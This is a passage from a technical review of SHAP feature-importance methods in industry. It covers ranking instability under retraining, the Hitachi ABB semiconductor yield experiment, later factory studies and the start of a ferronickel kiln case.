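| California house prices, 8 inputs | 0.969 | – | 0.977 | 0.978 |

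The differences in the first two rows look tiny, partly because swapping similar inputs barely changes the score. If every run ranked the ten groups perfectly but ordered the five inputs within each group at random, the score would still average 0.990.

The large model's last place is weaker evidence for first-mover bias than Caraker and colleagues suggest. The model also came last when the inputs were uncorrelated, and at a correlation of 0.9 its prediction error was about 20% higher than the best single model's. A badly fitted model could have an unstable ranking for reasons other than first-mover bias.

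The breast cancer data are the most like a plant's, because they include several measurements of the same thing (the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei). Among the 30 inputs, 21 pairs have correlations above 0.9. Every run used the same rows, so the score of 0.376 reflects only training and model selection. Choosing the best of 200 models instead of 30 gave 0.339, so more tuning did not help. On the California data, where the correlations are weaker, a single model's ranking was already stable, and the improvement from DASH was not statistically significant.

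### The impossibility theorem

The collection of different models that predict almost equally well on the same data is known as the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that if two models in this set disagree about a pair of inputs, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

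- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever that model gives the first a higher importance, such as a larger mean absolute SHAP.
- It is stable if it stays the same whichever of the models the analyst happens to train.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order, with no ties.

To prove this, suppose one model gives load a higher importance than lime, and an equally good model gives lime the higher importance. A complete ranking has to put one variable first, say load. A stable ranking must then keep load first for the second model too. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put lime first, which is a contradiction.

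The theorem does not establish how often retraining would produce the second model, since it would hold even if only one run in a million did. To show that reversals are common, Caraker and colleagues also assume that the two inputs are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns would leave the statistical relations in the data unchanged. They further assume that training involves chance and has no built-in bias toward either input. Under these assumptions, each order comes up half the time.

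The result requires exactly interchangeable inputs, which real inputs seldom are. The paper's abstract omits this condition when it says that no ranking can have all three properties "when features are collinear". Two uncorrelated inputs with exactly equal effects could also change places on retraining, although Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as a way around the impossibility. Correlation makes the problem worse because a model can shift credit between correlated inputs with little loss of accuracy, so even inputs with somewhat different effects can change places.

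With row and column sampling switched off, XGBoost produced the same model for all 50 seeds, so identical rankings across seeds under those settings are not evidence that the rankings are stable. When Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed but trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs of inputs in the breast cancer data still became unstable, compared with 67 when they varied the seed and let XGBoost sample rows.

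### How uneven the credit becomes

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how far a boosted model favours the first of two similar inputs. Once the model has used $A$, only the part of $B$ that $A$ cannot predict is still useful, and that part has a variance of $1-r^2$. If the number of splits on each input follows its remaining signal, and SHAP values are proportional to the number of splits, then

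$$\frac{\text{importance of the first input}}{\text{importance of the second}}=\frac{1}{1-r^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The measured ratios of split counts were much smaller, at 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees three levels deep, 1.9 for six levels and 2.5 for ten.

One reason is that a single split only separates high values from low ones, which captures at most $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed input. Caraker and colleagues therefore correct the ratio to

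$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha r^2},$$

with $\alpha$ about 0.60 when fitted to single-split trees. This gives 1.9 at a correlation of 0.9. The correction works less well for deep trees. At ten levels the ratio was already 2.2 at a correlation of only 0.3, so most of the imbalance there had little to do with correlation. The link between splits and SHAP values is loose too, and the authors themselves treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude guide. An engineer should expect one of two equally useful sensors to get perhaps twice the credit of the other, not five times.

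Other kinds of model divide credit differently. A random forest trains its trees independently, so earlier trees don't affect later ones, and the ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows. Caraker and colleagues give an infinite ratio for lasso at any correlation above zero, because they assume it keeps one input from each correlated group and drops the rest. That can happen with few rows and nearly identical inputs. But with enough data, lasso gives two equally useful inputs equal coefficients unless they are perfectly correlated. The paper tests neither claim, but the first-mover experiments include random forests. On the breast cancer data, their stability was 0.922, close to the 0.925 for DASH. In the simulation with a correlation of 0.9, their prediction error was about 60% higher than that of the boosted models in DASH, so the extra stability can come with lower accuracy.

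### A survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They examined pairs of inputs with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a pair as unstable if more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked the two inputs in the opposite order from the majority. They counted a dataset as unstable if it had at least one such pair, and 52 of the 77 (68%) did.

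The survey counted a dataset as unstable if the ranking of even one pair of inputs was unstable, including a pair near the bottom of the bar chart. The resulting 68% is described in the paper's introduction as the share of datasets in which the "most important feature" changes, which the survey did not measure. Datasets with more inputs have more pairs and so more chances to be counted, which probably explains much of why 93% of datasets with 20 or more inputs were unstable, compared with 35% of smaller ones.

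Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative figure because 20 models often miss a borderline pair. If the true rate of disagreement is 10%, the survey would flag the pair only 32% of the time. But 20 models can also overstate disagreement. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of being flagged, so a dataset with dozens of such pairs would probably count as unstable by chance. The datasets also come mostly from a machine learning benchmark, not from plants. Plant records often have 20 or more correlated inputs, so their rankings are unlikely to be much more stable, but the survey is not enough to estimate a rate for them.

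### Inputs that keep their order

Many correlated inputs can still be ranked reliably. In a set of 32,581 loans from Lending Club, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, and two other pairs of inputs had correlations of at least 0.5. None of the three pairs changed order on retraining, because the inputs in each pair differed clearly in importance. In the breast cancer data, two inputs with a correlation of 0.82 changed order in 2% of cases, while the largest perimeter and largest area, which had a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance, changed order in 48%.

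Whether retraining changes the order of two correlated inputs depends on how much their effects differ. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found that inputs with equal coefficients changed order about half the time, and inputs with coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5 never did. For coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9, the paper gives inconsistent rates, 48% in one table and zero in another. The safest course is to test whether the pairs that matter change order in the dataset at hand.

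A ranking that stays the same after retraining may still be useless for running a plant. In the steel plant data, carbon dioxide emissions would probably rank first with any seed, because they result directly from energy use.

### Averaging, and reporting ties

Both papers address this by retraining the model many times, computing SHAP for each version, and averaging the results. If chance inflates the attribution for load in one model and for lime in another, averaging tends to cancel the two errors. The papers report as tied any inputs that are still too close to separate, which makes the ranking more stable but less complete.

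Plain averaging over seeds is enough in many cases. In the simulations with linear effects, it was as stable as DASH and needed no special software. DASH did better on the breast cancer data and in the simulation with nonlinear effects and interactions, perhaps because its models differ in more than their seeds. Neither method made the rankings in that simulation fully stable, because models that learn different interactions give the same input different SHAP values for reasons unrelated to first-mover bias.

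Averaging can also move credit to inputs that have no effect on the outcome. Caraker and colleagues simulated two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, only one of which affected the outcome. The other input received 6.8% of the credit from the best single model, 7.4% from averaging over seeds and 8.9% from DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, its share under DASH rose to 17.3%. These shares are small, but more retraining would not remove them.

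The averaged ranking also describes a collection of models, and may differ from the ranking for the model a plant has installed. To find out why the installed model raised an alarm, an engineer needs that model's SHAP values. The averaged ranking is better for deciding which variables to investigate, because it depends less on the random seed.

Conditional SHAP does not settle the order of two interchangeable inputs, because the same proof applies to it. Replacing SHAP with the shuffling check does not help either. On the breast cancer data, 91% of all pairs were unstable under shuffling, compared with 41% under TreeSHAP.

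### Testing a pair

An analyst needs a rule for deciding when two inputs are tied, because averages from a limited number of models will almost never be exactly equal. Caraker and colleagues propose a simple test. For each of $M$ retrained models, subtract one input's mean absolute SHAP from the other's. Let $d$ be the average of these differences, ignoring its sign, and $s$ their standard deviation. Then

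$$Z=\frac{d}{s/\sqrt M},$$

and the inputs count as tied if $Z$ is below 1.96.

Suppose five models give differences of 0.6, −0.3, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.2 between load and lime. The average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so $Z$ is 0.46 and the two are tied. (With only five models, a standard $t$-test would require a value of 2.78 instead of 1.96.)

A high $Z$ means that the averaged order is probably right, but a single model may not reproduce it. Caraker and colleagues describe pairs above 1.96 as having stable rankings, without separating the stability of the average from that of a single model. With 25 models, a $Z$ of 1.96 corresponds to a gap of 0.39 standard deviations, and by their formula a single retrained model would reverse a pair with that gap 35% of the time.

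Comparing two models is also a weak check, because if each has a 42% chance of getting a pair in the wrong order, they will agree about half the time. Agreement on a few well-separated inputs is more informative. This applies to the Hitachi study in the next section, which compares two models.

### How many models to train

The standard deviation of the average difference shrinks with the square root of the number of models. If the differences are roughly normal, the chance that the average puts the pair in the wrong order is

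$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d\sqrt M}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $d$ and $s$ are now the true gap and noise. This chance is 5% when $d\sqrt M/s=1.645$. Squaring both sides gives the number of models needed:

$$M=2.71\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}.$$

For noise of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, this is 2.71 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 67.75, which rounds up to 68 models.

| Models averaged | Chance of the wrong order |
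|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 25 | 16% |
| 68 | 5% |

Halving the gap would quadruple the number of models needed. With 68 models, the order would be right 95% of the time, but the expected $Z$ is only 1.65, so the pair would still count as a tie under the $Z$ test in about 62% of cases. Passing the test 80% of the time would take nearly 200 models.

Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating $d$ and $s$ from a pilot run of five models, which is risky for close pairs. With noise of 0.5, the average of five differences has a standard error of 0.22, more than twice the true gap of 0.1 in this example. The estimated gap could easily be 0.3, for which the formula gives 8 models, or 0.02, for which it gives nearly 1,700. It is more sensible to set $d$ in advance to the smallest gap that would affect a decision, and report anything smaller as a tie.

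In the breast cancer data, the gap between the largest perimeter and largest area is about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula gives about 120 as the number of models needed. The observed rate of reversals fell from 45% with one model to 30% with 25. The paper reports that it reached zero with 50, but there were only 50 models to draw from, so every average of 50 was probably the same. The formula predicts a rate of about 14% for 50 models.

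Retraining takes little computing time for most plant datasets. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models with 500 inputs and tested the correlated pairs in two and a half minutes.

### Changes that have other causes

Some rankings change even when the model stays the same, because KernelSHAP relies on sampling. Caraker and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one fixed neural network, with new background rows each time. By the 10% criterion, 11% of the pairs were unstable with 50 background rows and 4% with 200. Retraining the network made 87% of the pairs unstable, so a larger KernelSHAP sample would have removed only a small part of the instability.

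Deliberately changing the background data can also reverse a ranking, as it did in the two-switch example. Averaging over models would not help in that case, so the analyst has to choose a background that suits the question and state it. The rows being explained should also stay the same across models. For the breast cancer models, 162 pairs were unstable when each model had its own test rows, but only 102 were unstable when all the models shared one test set.

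New records can change a ranking too. Caraker and colleagues separated this effect from that of training by combining seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds, at a correlation of 0.9. For the best single model, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in importance and the choice of dataset for 38%. DASH reduced the variation due to the model by 86%, but the variation due to the data by only 31%. An average over hundreds of models can therefore be very stable on one set of records and still change with new records from the plant.

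In a plant, a change in ranking between periods may also be real, because catalysts age, heat exchangers foul and operators adopt new routines. Caraker and colleagues simulated drift by adding 5% noise to a dataset in each of 50 rounds of retraining. By round 31, the rank correlation with the original ranking had fallen to 0.18. Accumulated noise is a poor imitation of a changing process, but the result shows why a comparison of one model from last year with one from this year is hard to interpret. A better comparison averages several models for each period. If the two averages differ by much more than the models within each period do, the difference comes from the records, and the engineer can look for a cause in the plant.

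### Intervals for SHAP values

Error bars would make a SHAP bar chart easier to judge, but many leave out the variation from retraining. One common method resamples the rows over which the SHAP values are averaged and keeps the model fixed. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found that this resampling left the rate of reversals at 19%, the same as for a single model. Averaging over 25 models reduced it to 4%.

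*Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel, 2025) presents RuleSHAP, a method that accounts for uncertainty about the model itself. It fits a weighted sum of the inputs and yes-or-no rules taken from decision trees, such as "temperature above 900 °C and feed rate below 40 tonnes an hour". The fit is Bayesian, so it produces many plausible sets of weights instead of one. RuleSHAP computes marginal SHAP values for each set, and their spread gives a credible interval, a range that contains the value with a stated probability under the model's assumptions.

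For an input that enters the model only as a linear term, the interval for the SHAP value is easy to work out by hand. In the earlier furnace example, a coefficient of 3 and a temperature 4 degrees above average gave a SHAP value of 12. If the 95% interval for the coefficient runs from 2 to 4, the interval for the SHAP value runs from 8 to 16.

The rules are harder to handle because searching the data for rules that fit makes those rules look more certain than they are. Spadaccini and colleagues reduce this problem by growing the trees on artificial outcomes, made by adding random noise to a first forest's predictions. They also use a prior that pulls weak effects towards zero, with separate controls for rules and linear terms so that many useless rules do not suppress a real linear effect.

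They applied RuleSHAP to cholesterol and blood pressure, and its assumptions suit a medical survey better than a plant. The model assumes that errors in different rows are independent. Plant readings taken a few minutes apart usually share the same disturbances, so the intervals would probably be too narrow unless the analyst thinned the records or modelled the dependence. The intervals also apply only to RuleSHAP's own model, not to an XGBoost model that a plant already uses. The method is still in development, according to *Making shapley values useful for scientific inference*, a September 2026 news item from RC Trust, the German research centre where Fokkema works.

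Load and lime are correlated, so a set of weights that attributes more to one attributes less to the other. Each could therefore have a wide interval even though their combined contribution is known quite precisely. To compare them, the analyst should subtract one SHAP value from the other within each set of weights and look at the spread of the differences.

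## Semiconductor yield: a SHAP ranking tested by a field experiment

Averaging SHAP over retrained models can make a ranking stable, but testing whether acting on the ranking improves the plant requires changing the plant and measuring the result. Senoner and colleagues used SHAP to choose two changes to the production of a transistor chip at Hitachi ABB Power Grids' semiconductor factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland. The company then tested both changes in a controlled experiment.

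### Two hundred steps and one yield figure

The factory makes its chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, which go through 200 process steps in batches of 25. It then cuts each wafer into 62 chips and tests every chip electrically. The yield is the share of chips that pass. Because the test comes at the end, a low yield does not show which step caused the failures.

Senoner and colleagues had records of 1,197 batches, or about 1.8 million chips. Each batch had 3,614 measured parameters, such as gas pressures, layer thicknesses and counts of particles and scratches. To keep the true yield confidential, the company rescaled it so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best scored 100. On this scale, the mean was 82.1, the median was 85.5 and the standard deviation was 12.3.

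Only one parameter, labelled x302, had a correlation with yield stronger than 0.25, so Senoner and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on 957 batches and tested it on the other 240. Its root mean square error was 9.1 units, against 12.4 for always predicting the average, so it explained about 46% of the variance. This makes it much weaker than most of the other models discussed so far.

### Adding up SHAP values by step

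Six of the ten parameters with the highest mean absolute SHAP came from the same step, number 25, in which a machine implants impurities into the silicon to change its conductivity. Senoner and colleagues scored whole steps by adding up the scores of their parameters:

$$\text{importance of step }k=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{step }k}\text{mean absolute SHAP of }x_j.$$

Step 25 had the highest score, 4.18. Step 166, an etching step that removes material from the wafer, came second with 2.30. The score was below 0.1 for 159 of the 200 steps.

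Grouping SHAP scores by process step helps because measurements from one machine tend to move together, so a model can use any of them. Suppose one trained model gives two pressure readings from the same step scores of 0.7 and 0.1, and a retrained model gives them 0.3 and 0.5. The readings switch order, but the step's total is still 0.8. The total is also more relevant to the engineers' decision, because they had to choose where to look in a line of 200 steps.

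The method can give a step with many parameters a high score because of noise. Step 166 has 173 parameters. The highest score among them was 0.53, but the other 172 contributed about 0.01 each and together made up three-quarters of the step's total. An analyst could check for this by shuffling the yields, retraining the model and seeing what a step of that size scores when its parameters have no real relationship to yield.

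Adding absolute values also ignores cancellation. If a batch's gas pressure and gas flow have SHAP values of +2 and −2, the step's net contribution to that prediction is zero, yet both values count towards the step's importance. Senoner and colleagues chose this deliberately so that opposing effects within a step would not hide each other. That is reasonable for finding steps worth inspecting, but the resulting score is not an estimate of how much the step changes the yield.

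### From a ranking to a choice of machine

The company agreed to test only two changes, because the line was busy and wafers are expensive to make. The ranking pointed to steps 25 and 166, but none of the parameters measured there could be set directly. The process engineers suggested that the measurements might depend on which machine performed the step. The factory had three machines for step 25 and four for step 166, and could choose among them.

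Senoner and colleagues then scored each machine. For every batch the machine had processed, they added up the SHAP values of the step's parameters, this time keeping the signs. The machine's score was the average of these totals.

| Step | Machine | Average SHAP total |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (implantation) | QI613 | −13.40 |
| 25 (implantation) | QI614 | −11.42 |
| 25 (implantation) | QI615 | +2.40 |
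| 166 (etching) | QP211 | −0.86 |
| 166 (etching) | QP212 | +1.57 |
| 166 (etching) | QP232 | −12.54 |
| 166 (etching) | QP233 | −13.48 |

The proposed changes were to send wafers through QI615 in step 25 and QP212 in step 166. The company confirmed that this would not create a new bottleneck, since the other machines could do implantation and etching work elsewhere in the line.

Of the 240 test batches, those processed on both preferred machines yielded 22.7 units more on average than the rest. But the two sets of batches may have differed in other ways, such as when the factory made them or which machines it used for the other 198 steps. Senoner and colleagues recognised this and then ran an experiment.

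### The experiment on 24 wafers

Hitachi ABB split one new batch of 24 wafers into four groups of six. Each group went through a different combination of the worst and best machines in the two steps, and received identical treatment everywhere else. This 2 × 2 factorial design shows the effect of each change alone and of both together. Because the groups differed only in those machines, a confounder such as a bad lot of silicon could not explain a difference between them.

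| Group | Step 25 | Step 166 | Forecast from SHAP | Measured yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | QI613 (worst) | QP233 (worst) | 55.2 | 38.2 |
| 2 | QI615 (best) | QP233 (worst) | 71.0 | 50.6 |
| 3 | QI613 (worst) | QP212 (best) | 70.3 | 85.7 |
| 4 | QI615 (best) | QP212 (best) | 86.1 | 86.0 |

The forecast column adds the two machines' SHAP totals to the historical average of 82.1, assuming that the effects are additive and the other steps are average. Senoner and colleagues did not make these forecasts. The forecast is almost exact for the recommended route and 15 to 20 units off for the other three.

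With both changes, Group 4's yield was 47.8 units higher than Group 1's. Production as a whole could not gain nearly that much, because Group 1 went through the worst machine in both steps and most ordinary batches did not. The average historical batch already scored 82.1, only 3.9 units below Group 4.

The paper's abstract reports a 21.7% cut in yield loss, based on this second comparison, between Group 4 and the historical average. The company calculated the 21.7% from the true yields, but the rescaled yields give nearly the same figure. The historical average was 17.9 units short of 100 and Group 4 was 14.0 units short, a reduction of about 22%.

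The 21.7% is a fairer estimate of what the factory stood to gain, but the evidence for it is much weaker. It comes from comparing six wafers from one batch with years of production, so the experimental controls do not apply. The gap of 3.9 units is less than a third of the standard deviation between batches, and nearly half of all historical batches did better than Group 4. The comparison with Group 1 is far stronger evidence that the choice of machine matters.

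After seeing the results, the company's experts suggested physical causes: QI613 and QI614 tended to shed particles onto the wafers, and one type of etching machine had a loading mechanism that scratched them. These are machine faults, and the parameters in the model probably served mainly to identify which machine had processed a wafer. Adjusting x302 itself, had that been possible, might not have improved the yield.

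### Why the second-ranked step gave the larger gain

Step 25 had nearly twice the importance of step 166, yet changing its machine alone raised the yield by only 12.4 units, compared with 47.5 for step 166. Senoner and colleagues explain that the importance score covers all batches in the training data, and that the factory had used the bad machines in step 25 more often than those in step 166. They consider this a strength, since a common fault does a factory more harm than a rare one of the same severity.

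The effect of frequency is easy to calculate. Suppose a share $p$ of batches goes through a faulty machine that lowers the yield by $D$ units. The average batch loses $pD$, so a batch from the faulty machine gets a SHAP value of $-(1-p)D$ and any other batch gets $+pD$. Averaging the sizes gives

$$\text{mean absolute SHAP}=2p(1-p)D.$$

For a fault that lowers yield by 15 units, this is 4.2 if 17% of batches go through the faulty machine and 2.2 if 8% do. The paper does not give the actual shares, but these two would roughly reproduce the scores of 4.18 and 2.30 if the faults were equally severe. As with the sampled ranges in the carbon capture study, the ranking depends partly on how often each condition appears in the data.

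However, frequency does not explain the experiment's results. The gap between the SHAP values of the faulty machine and the good one is $D$, whatever the value of $p$. The model's machine scores give a gap of 15.8 units for step 25 and 15.1 for step 166. This implied nearly equal gains, but in the experiment one gain was almost four times as large as the other.

Several things could have caused this error. If batches that went through a bad machine in one step often went through one in the other, the model could not easily separate the effects of the two faults and may have attributed some of the damage done in step 166 to step 25. Boosted trees also tend to underestimate effects that appear in only a few batches. Or the scratching may have been worse on the day of the experiment than in the historical records.

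Measured separately, the two gains total 59.9 units, but making both changes together gained 47.8. With the good etching machine already in place, switching the implantation machine added only 0.3 units. Applying Shapley's rule to the four measured yields credits step 25 with 6.35 units (the average of 12.4 and 0.3) and step 166 with 41.45 (the average of 47.5 and 35.4). By this measure of the plant itself, SHAP ranked the two steps in the wrong order for the batch tested.

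The experiment found a combined effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Senoner and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a damaged chip cannot be restored, but permanent damage should make the combined effect larger than the sum. Suppose that, out of 100 chips, one machine ruins 20 and the other ruins 30, including 10 that both ruin, so that 40 fail. Replacing only the first machine saves 10 chips and replacing only the second saves 20, but replacing both saves all 40, more than the sum of 30. Perhaps particles do most of their harm on wafers that the etching machine also scratches.

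Chance is another possible explanation, since the paper gives only one yield for each group and doesn't report how much the six wafers in each group varied. The effect of the etching machine was so large with either implantation machine that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for an effect of the implantation machine, which was used in the step that SHAP ranked first, is much weaker.

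The experiment also did not test the whole ranking. It showed that at least one of two highly ranked steps was worth changing, but no group received a change to a low-ranked step or to one that engineers had picked without SHAP. Including such groups would have shown how much the ranking improved on other ways of choosing which steps to change.

### What other methods found

Senoner and colleagues made part of this comparison on the historical data by repeating the analysis with a random forest, which predicted about as well as the boosted trees. The two models' rankings of the 200 steps had a correlation of 0.93, and the random forest identified the same two steps and two machines. The retraining experiments showed that two models are too few to settle the order of variables of similar importance, but these two steps stood out clearly. Both models learned from the same records, though, so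 they would share any error caused by a confounder.

Lasso kept only x302, so engineers relying on it would have gone to step 25 and missed step 166. In the experiment, fixing only step 25 left the yield at 50.6. Adding squared terms and interactions to the lasso model revealed nothing more. A single decision tree also did badly, since its splits suggested that QP233 had no harmful effect.

These results favour a flexible model over a linear one, but they do not show that SHAP was needed to find the faults. A simpler approach would be to compare the average yield of the machines available at each step. If 8% of batches went through etching machines that lowered yield by 15 units, using one of those machines would have a correlation of about −0.33 with yield, stronger than that of any measured parameter except x302. Unlike the model, this comparison would not adjust for the other steps, but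 it would be quick to run and easy to explain. Senoner and colleagues do not report trying it.

Idé and Miyaguchi (2025), in *Cross-Process Defect Attribution Using Potential Loss Analysis*, also criticise this use of Shapley values because it takes little account of the order of the steps and measures each contribution from an arbitrary reference point. Their alternative estimates the best result a wafer can still achieve after each step and attributes any drop in that estimate to the step. With this method, a faulty machine's effect on a wafer would not look smaller just because many other wafers had gone through the same machine.

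They also point out that conventional experiments are often impractical in chip factories, where a modern process can have more than a thousand steps and far too many adjustable parameters to vary systematically. At Hitachi ABB, SHAP made an experiment practical by narrowing 200 steps to two. It ranked those two in the wrong order, but that mattered little for choosing what to test.

### The rollout to a second product

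Hitachi ABB then applied the method to another transistor chip, which had an unusually low yield that nobody could explain. The engineers used the ranking to identify two etching steps and made one change in each. Yield loss in July and August 2020 was 51.3% lower than from February to June. Lasso had found no useful parameter for this product, and correlation analysis and expert knowledge, the company's usual tools, had not identified either step.

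The improvement was large and lasted the whole two months, but this time there was no control group. The company picked the product because it was doing badly, and such products often recover somewhat unaided. Other changes in the factory that summer could also have contributed. The reported significance level (p < 0.001) makes chance variation between chips an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out either of these. The ETH Board's *Improving quality through artificial intelligence*, a public account of the research, states that defective products fell by over 50% "in one experiment", but in the paper that figure comes from the rollout, and the experiment's figure is 21.7%.

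Senoner and colleagues write that their method relies on correlations and cannot guarantee a causal effect, so engineers should look for a plausible mechanism and then test the change. They also warn that the method cannot find a cause that never varied, such as an oven that always runs at the same wrong temperature. They expect it to work less well where much of the work is manual or where defects come from a supplier's materials, because the records often leave these causes out.

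### Later factory studies

Later studies that report improvements from SHAP or similar rankings mostly rely on weaker tests. In *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, Hong, Hong and colleagues (2025) report that the defect rate of moulded car windshield trim "decreases" from 1.00% to 0.21%. They used SHAP to select the main variables and response curves to choose a recommended range for each. They then filtered 3,995 test records to the 971 parts that the machine had already made within those ranges. Two of the 971 were defective, compared with 40 of the full set.

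Nobody changed a setting, so the machine's defect rate stayed the same. At a 1% defect rate, a random selection of 971 parts would include about ten defective ones, so the filter did find better parts. But those parts may have been better for another reason, such as a good lot of resin that happened to arrive while the pressures were in range. With slightly looser ranges, the filter kept 2,304 parts, and their defect rate was 0.87%, hardly better than the original.

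Engineers at a steel plant did act on a SHAP result. *Research on Online Traceability Methods for the Causes of Longitudinal Surface Crack* (2025) describes a new casting machine whose steel slabs often cracked lengthwise. SHAP ranked uneven heat flow through the mould first, so the engineers reduced the flow of cooling water on the mould's wide faces from 2,850 to 2,750 litres a minute as an emergency measure. They later found that the water was too hard and had left scale on the mould's copper plates. After they controlled the water quality, the crack rate, which had reached 3.2%, fell to 0.6%.

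As at Hitachi ABB, the ranking narrowed the search and people found the fault. Water hardness was not among the factors the study lists, so SHAP could not have identified it. Simpler methods, including a comparison of cracked and sound slabs against fixed limits, also pointed to uneven cooling. The evidence for the drop in cracks is a before-and-after comparison on a machine in its first months of production, when engineers were probably fixing other problems too. *The Controlling of Longitudinal Cracks Defect Based on BO-XGBoost Model* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also reports better product quality after a plant began using the paper's slab-casting model.

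In *Defect rate prediction and failure‐cause diagnosis in a mass‐production process*, Kaneko (2023) describes a similar case involving electrical components, but ranked the variables by the model's built-in importance scores rather than by SHAP. Two production dates that staff had thought irrelevant improved the predictions. Discussion of the process suggested that the real influence was the age of an auxiliary material, which the plant replaced periodically. A variable for the time since each replacement then ranked first. Kaneko reports that managing this variable reduced defects, but does not say by how much.

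*A Causal XAI Diagnosis and Optimization Framework for Hot-Rolled Strip Shape* (2026) compares actions chosen using ordinary SHAP with those chosen using a causal version that accounts for the order of production. The causal version averages only over feature orderings in which causes come before their effects. In the two-sensor example, if sensor 2 measured an upstream cause of what sensor 1 measures, sensor 2's conditional SHAP value would rise from 0.45 to 0.9, and sensor 1's would fall from 0.55 to 0.1.

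The study simulated adjusting the rolling parameters of defective steel strips, but didn't test the adjustments on the mill. In the simulation, 30.5% of the strips were still defective after adjustments based on ordinary SHAP, compared with 15.8% after adjustments based on the causal version. The causal version also depends on having the right causal order, which the study inferred partly from plant knowledge and partly from the same records.

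Another approach is to estimate the effect of a possible action directly, without ranking inputs first. *Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning* (2024) does this for an LED factory, where managers decide whether to rework a production lot partway through. The method estimates how much rework would change each lot's yield, so managers can use the estimates directly in that decision. It needs a short list of possible actions to start from, and at Hitachi ABB the SHAP ranking produced such a list.

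## Ferronickel kiln: top-ranked variables that are measurements, not settings

At Hitachi ABB, nobody could set the parameters that SHAP ranked highest, so the engineers had to work out what determined them. The same problem arises in a rotary kiln, which has few settings and many instruments. In *Operating Key Factor Analysis of a Rotary Kiln Using a Predictive Model*, Mun and Yoo (2024) applied SHAP to a kiln at SNNC, the ferronickel producer in Gwangyang, South Korea, where Mun works. They report that after the plant acted on the ranking, the kiln's product became 70 °C hotter and the next stage used 7.8% less electricity.

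### The kiln and its records

Ferronickel is an alloy of iron and nickel. At SNNC, wet ore and coal pass through a kiln, a long rotating steel cylinder heated by a burner. The heat dries the ore, drives off its chemically bound water and starts to remove its oxygen. The product, called calcine, leaves the kiln at 700 to 1,050 °C and goes to an electric furnace, which needs less electricity if the calcine arrives hotter.

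Calcine temperature is hard to measure. The calcine fills only 6–8% of the kiln's volume, the burner flame affects thermocouple readings, and thermocouples in the hottest zones last only a few months. Dust interferes with infrared instruments. A model that estimates the temperature from other readings would therefore be useful even if it did not identify causes.

Mun and Yoo used minute-by-minute data on about 30 inputs from April to September 2023. They trained four models on April to August and tested them on September. This is a fairer test than a random split, which would put nearly identical neighbouring minutes in both the training and test data. The preprint, *Operating Key Factor Analysis of a Rotary Kiln Using Predictive Model* (Moon and Yoo, 2024, with Mun's name spelled "Moon"), lists the errors in degrees. Of the three boosted-tree models, CatBoost had the lowest average error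 at 38 °C, followed by LightGBM at 39 °C and XGBoost at 42 °C. The fourth model, a neural network that reads the data as a sequence, had an error of 48 °C.

Neither version compares these errors with a simple baseline, such as always predicting the average temperature, so it is unclear how much of the variation CatBoost explains. The percentage error doesn't clarify this, because both versions give 3.6% for CatBoost, but 38 °C is 3.6% of about 1,060 °C, far above the kiln's average of 840 °C.

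The analysis uses 115,619 rows, or 44% of the 263,520 minutes in the six months. Mun and Yoo removed periods when the calcine temperature stayed below a threshold, often because of maintenance or lumps of fused material. Data cleaning as a whole reduced the models' average error from 60–70 °C to 38–45 °C. Some of that improvement came from repairing bad inputs, including a temperature sensor that periodically recorded 0 or 1, and some probably came from leaving out difficult periods that an operator still has to manage.

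### What ranked highest

SHAP put X10 first, followed by X9, X15 and X8. Mun and Yoo do not say what these codes stand for because of SNNC's confidentiality rules, but they discuss the kinds of variable involved. They write that the thermocouples nearest the calcine outlet correlate most strongly with calcine temperature, so X10 is probably a thermocouple, though they do not confirm it. They also discuss nitrogen oxides (NOx) and oxygen in the exhaust gas, and the kiln's rotation speed, which is the only setting among the variables they discuss here.

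A thermocouple near the outlet comes close to measuring the outcome, calcine temperature. The two readings may even share errors, since a stronger flame can raise both without making the calcine any hotter. During data cleaning, when two variables had similar meanings, Mun and Yoo dropped the one less strongly correlated with calcine temperature. This rule is sensible for prediction, but it tends to keep the variables closest to the outcome, such as these thermocouple readings, whether or not anyone can set them.

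Mun and Yoo attribute the relationship between calcine temperature and the exhaust gases to the temperature's effect on NOx and oxygen, which would make both gases consequences of the outcome their model predicts. An earlier SNNC study by Yoo, Park and Bae, *A Study on the Prediction of Nitrogen Oxide Emissions in Rotary Kiln*, used calcine temperature as one of the inputs to predict NOx. Both models are legitimate, because a correlation is useful for prediction in either direction. But an engineer who treated the inputs of both models as causes would conclude that NOx and calcine temperature cause each other.

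According to Yoo and colleagues, the burner flame, at about 1,600 °C, forms NOx as soon as operators add more burner coal, and carbon monoxide from burning coal removes some of that NOx further along the kiln if the kiln body is hot enough. Burner heat therefore raises both NOx and calcine temperature, while a hot kiln body is associated with hotter calcine and less NOx. The SHAP values for NOx could have either sign, depending on which effect dominated in the training data.

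### How measurements take credit from settings

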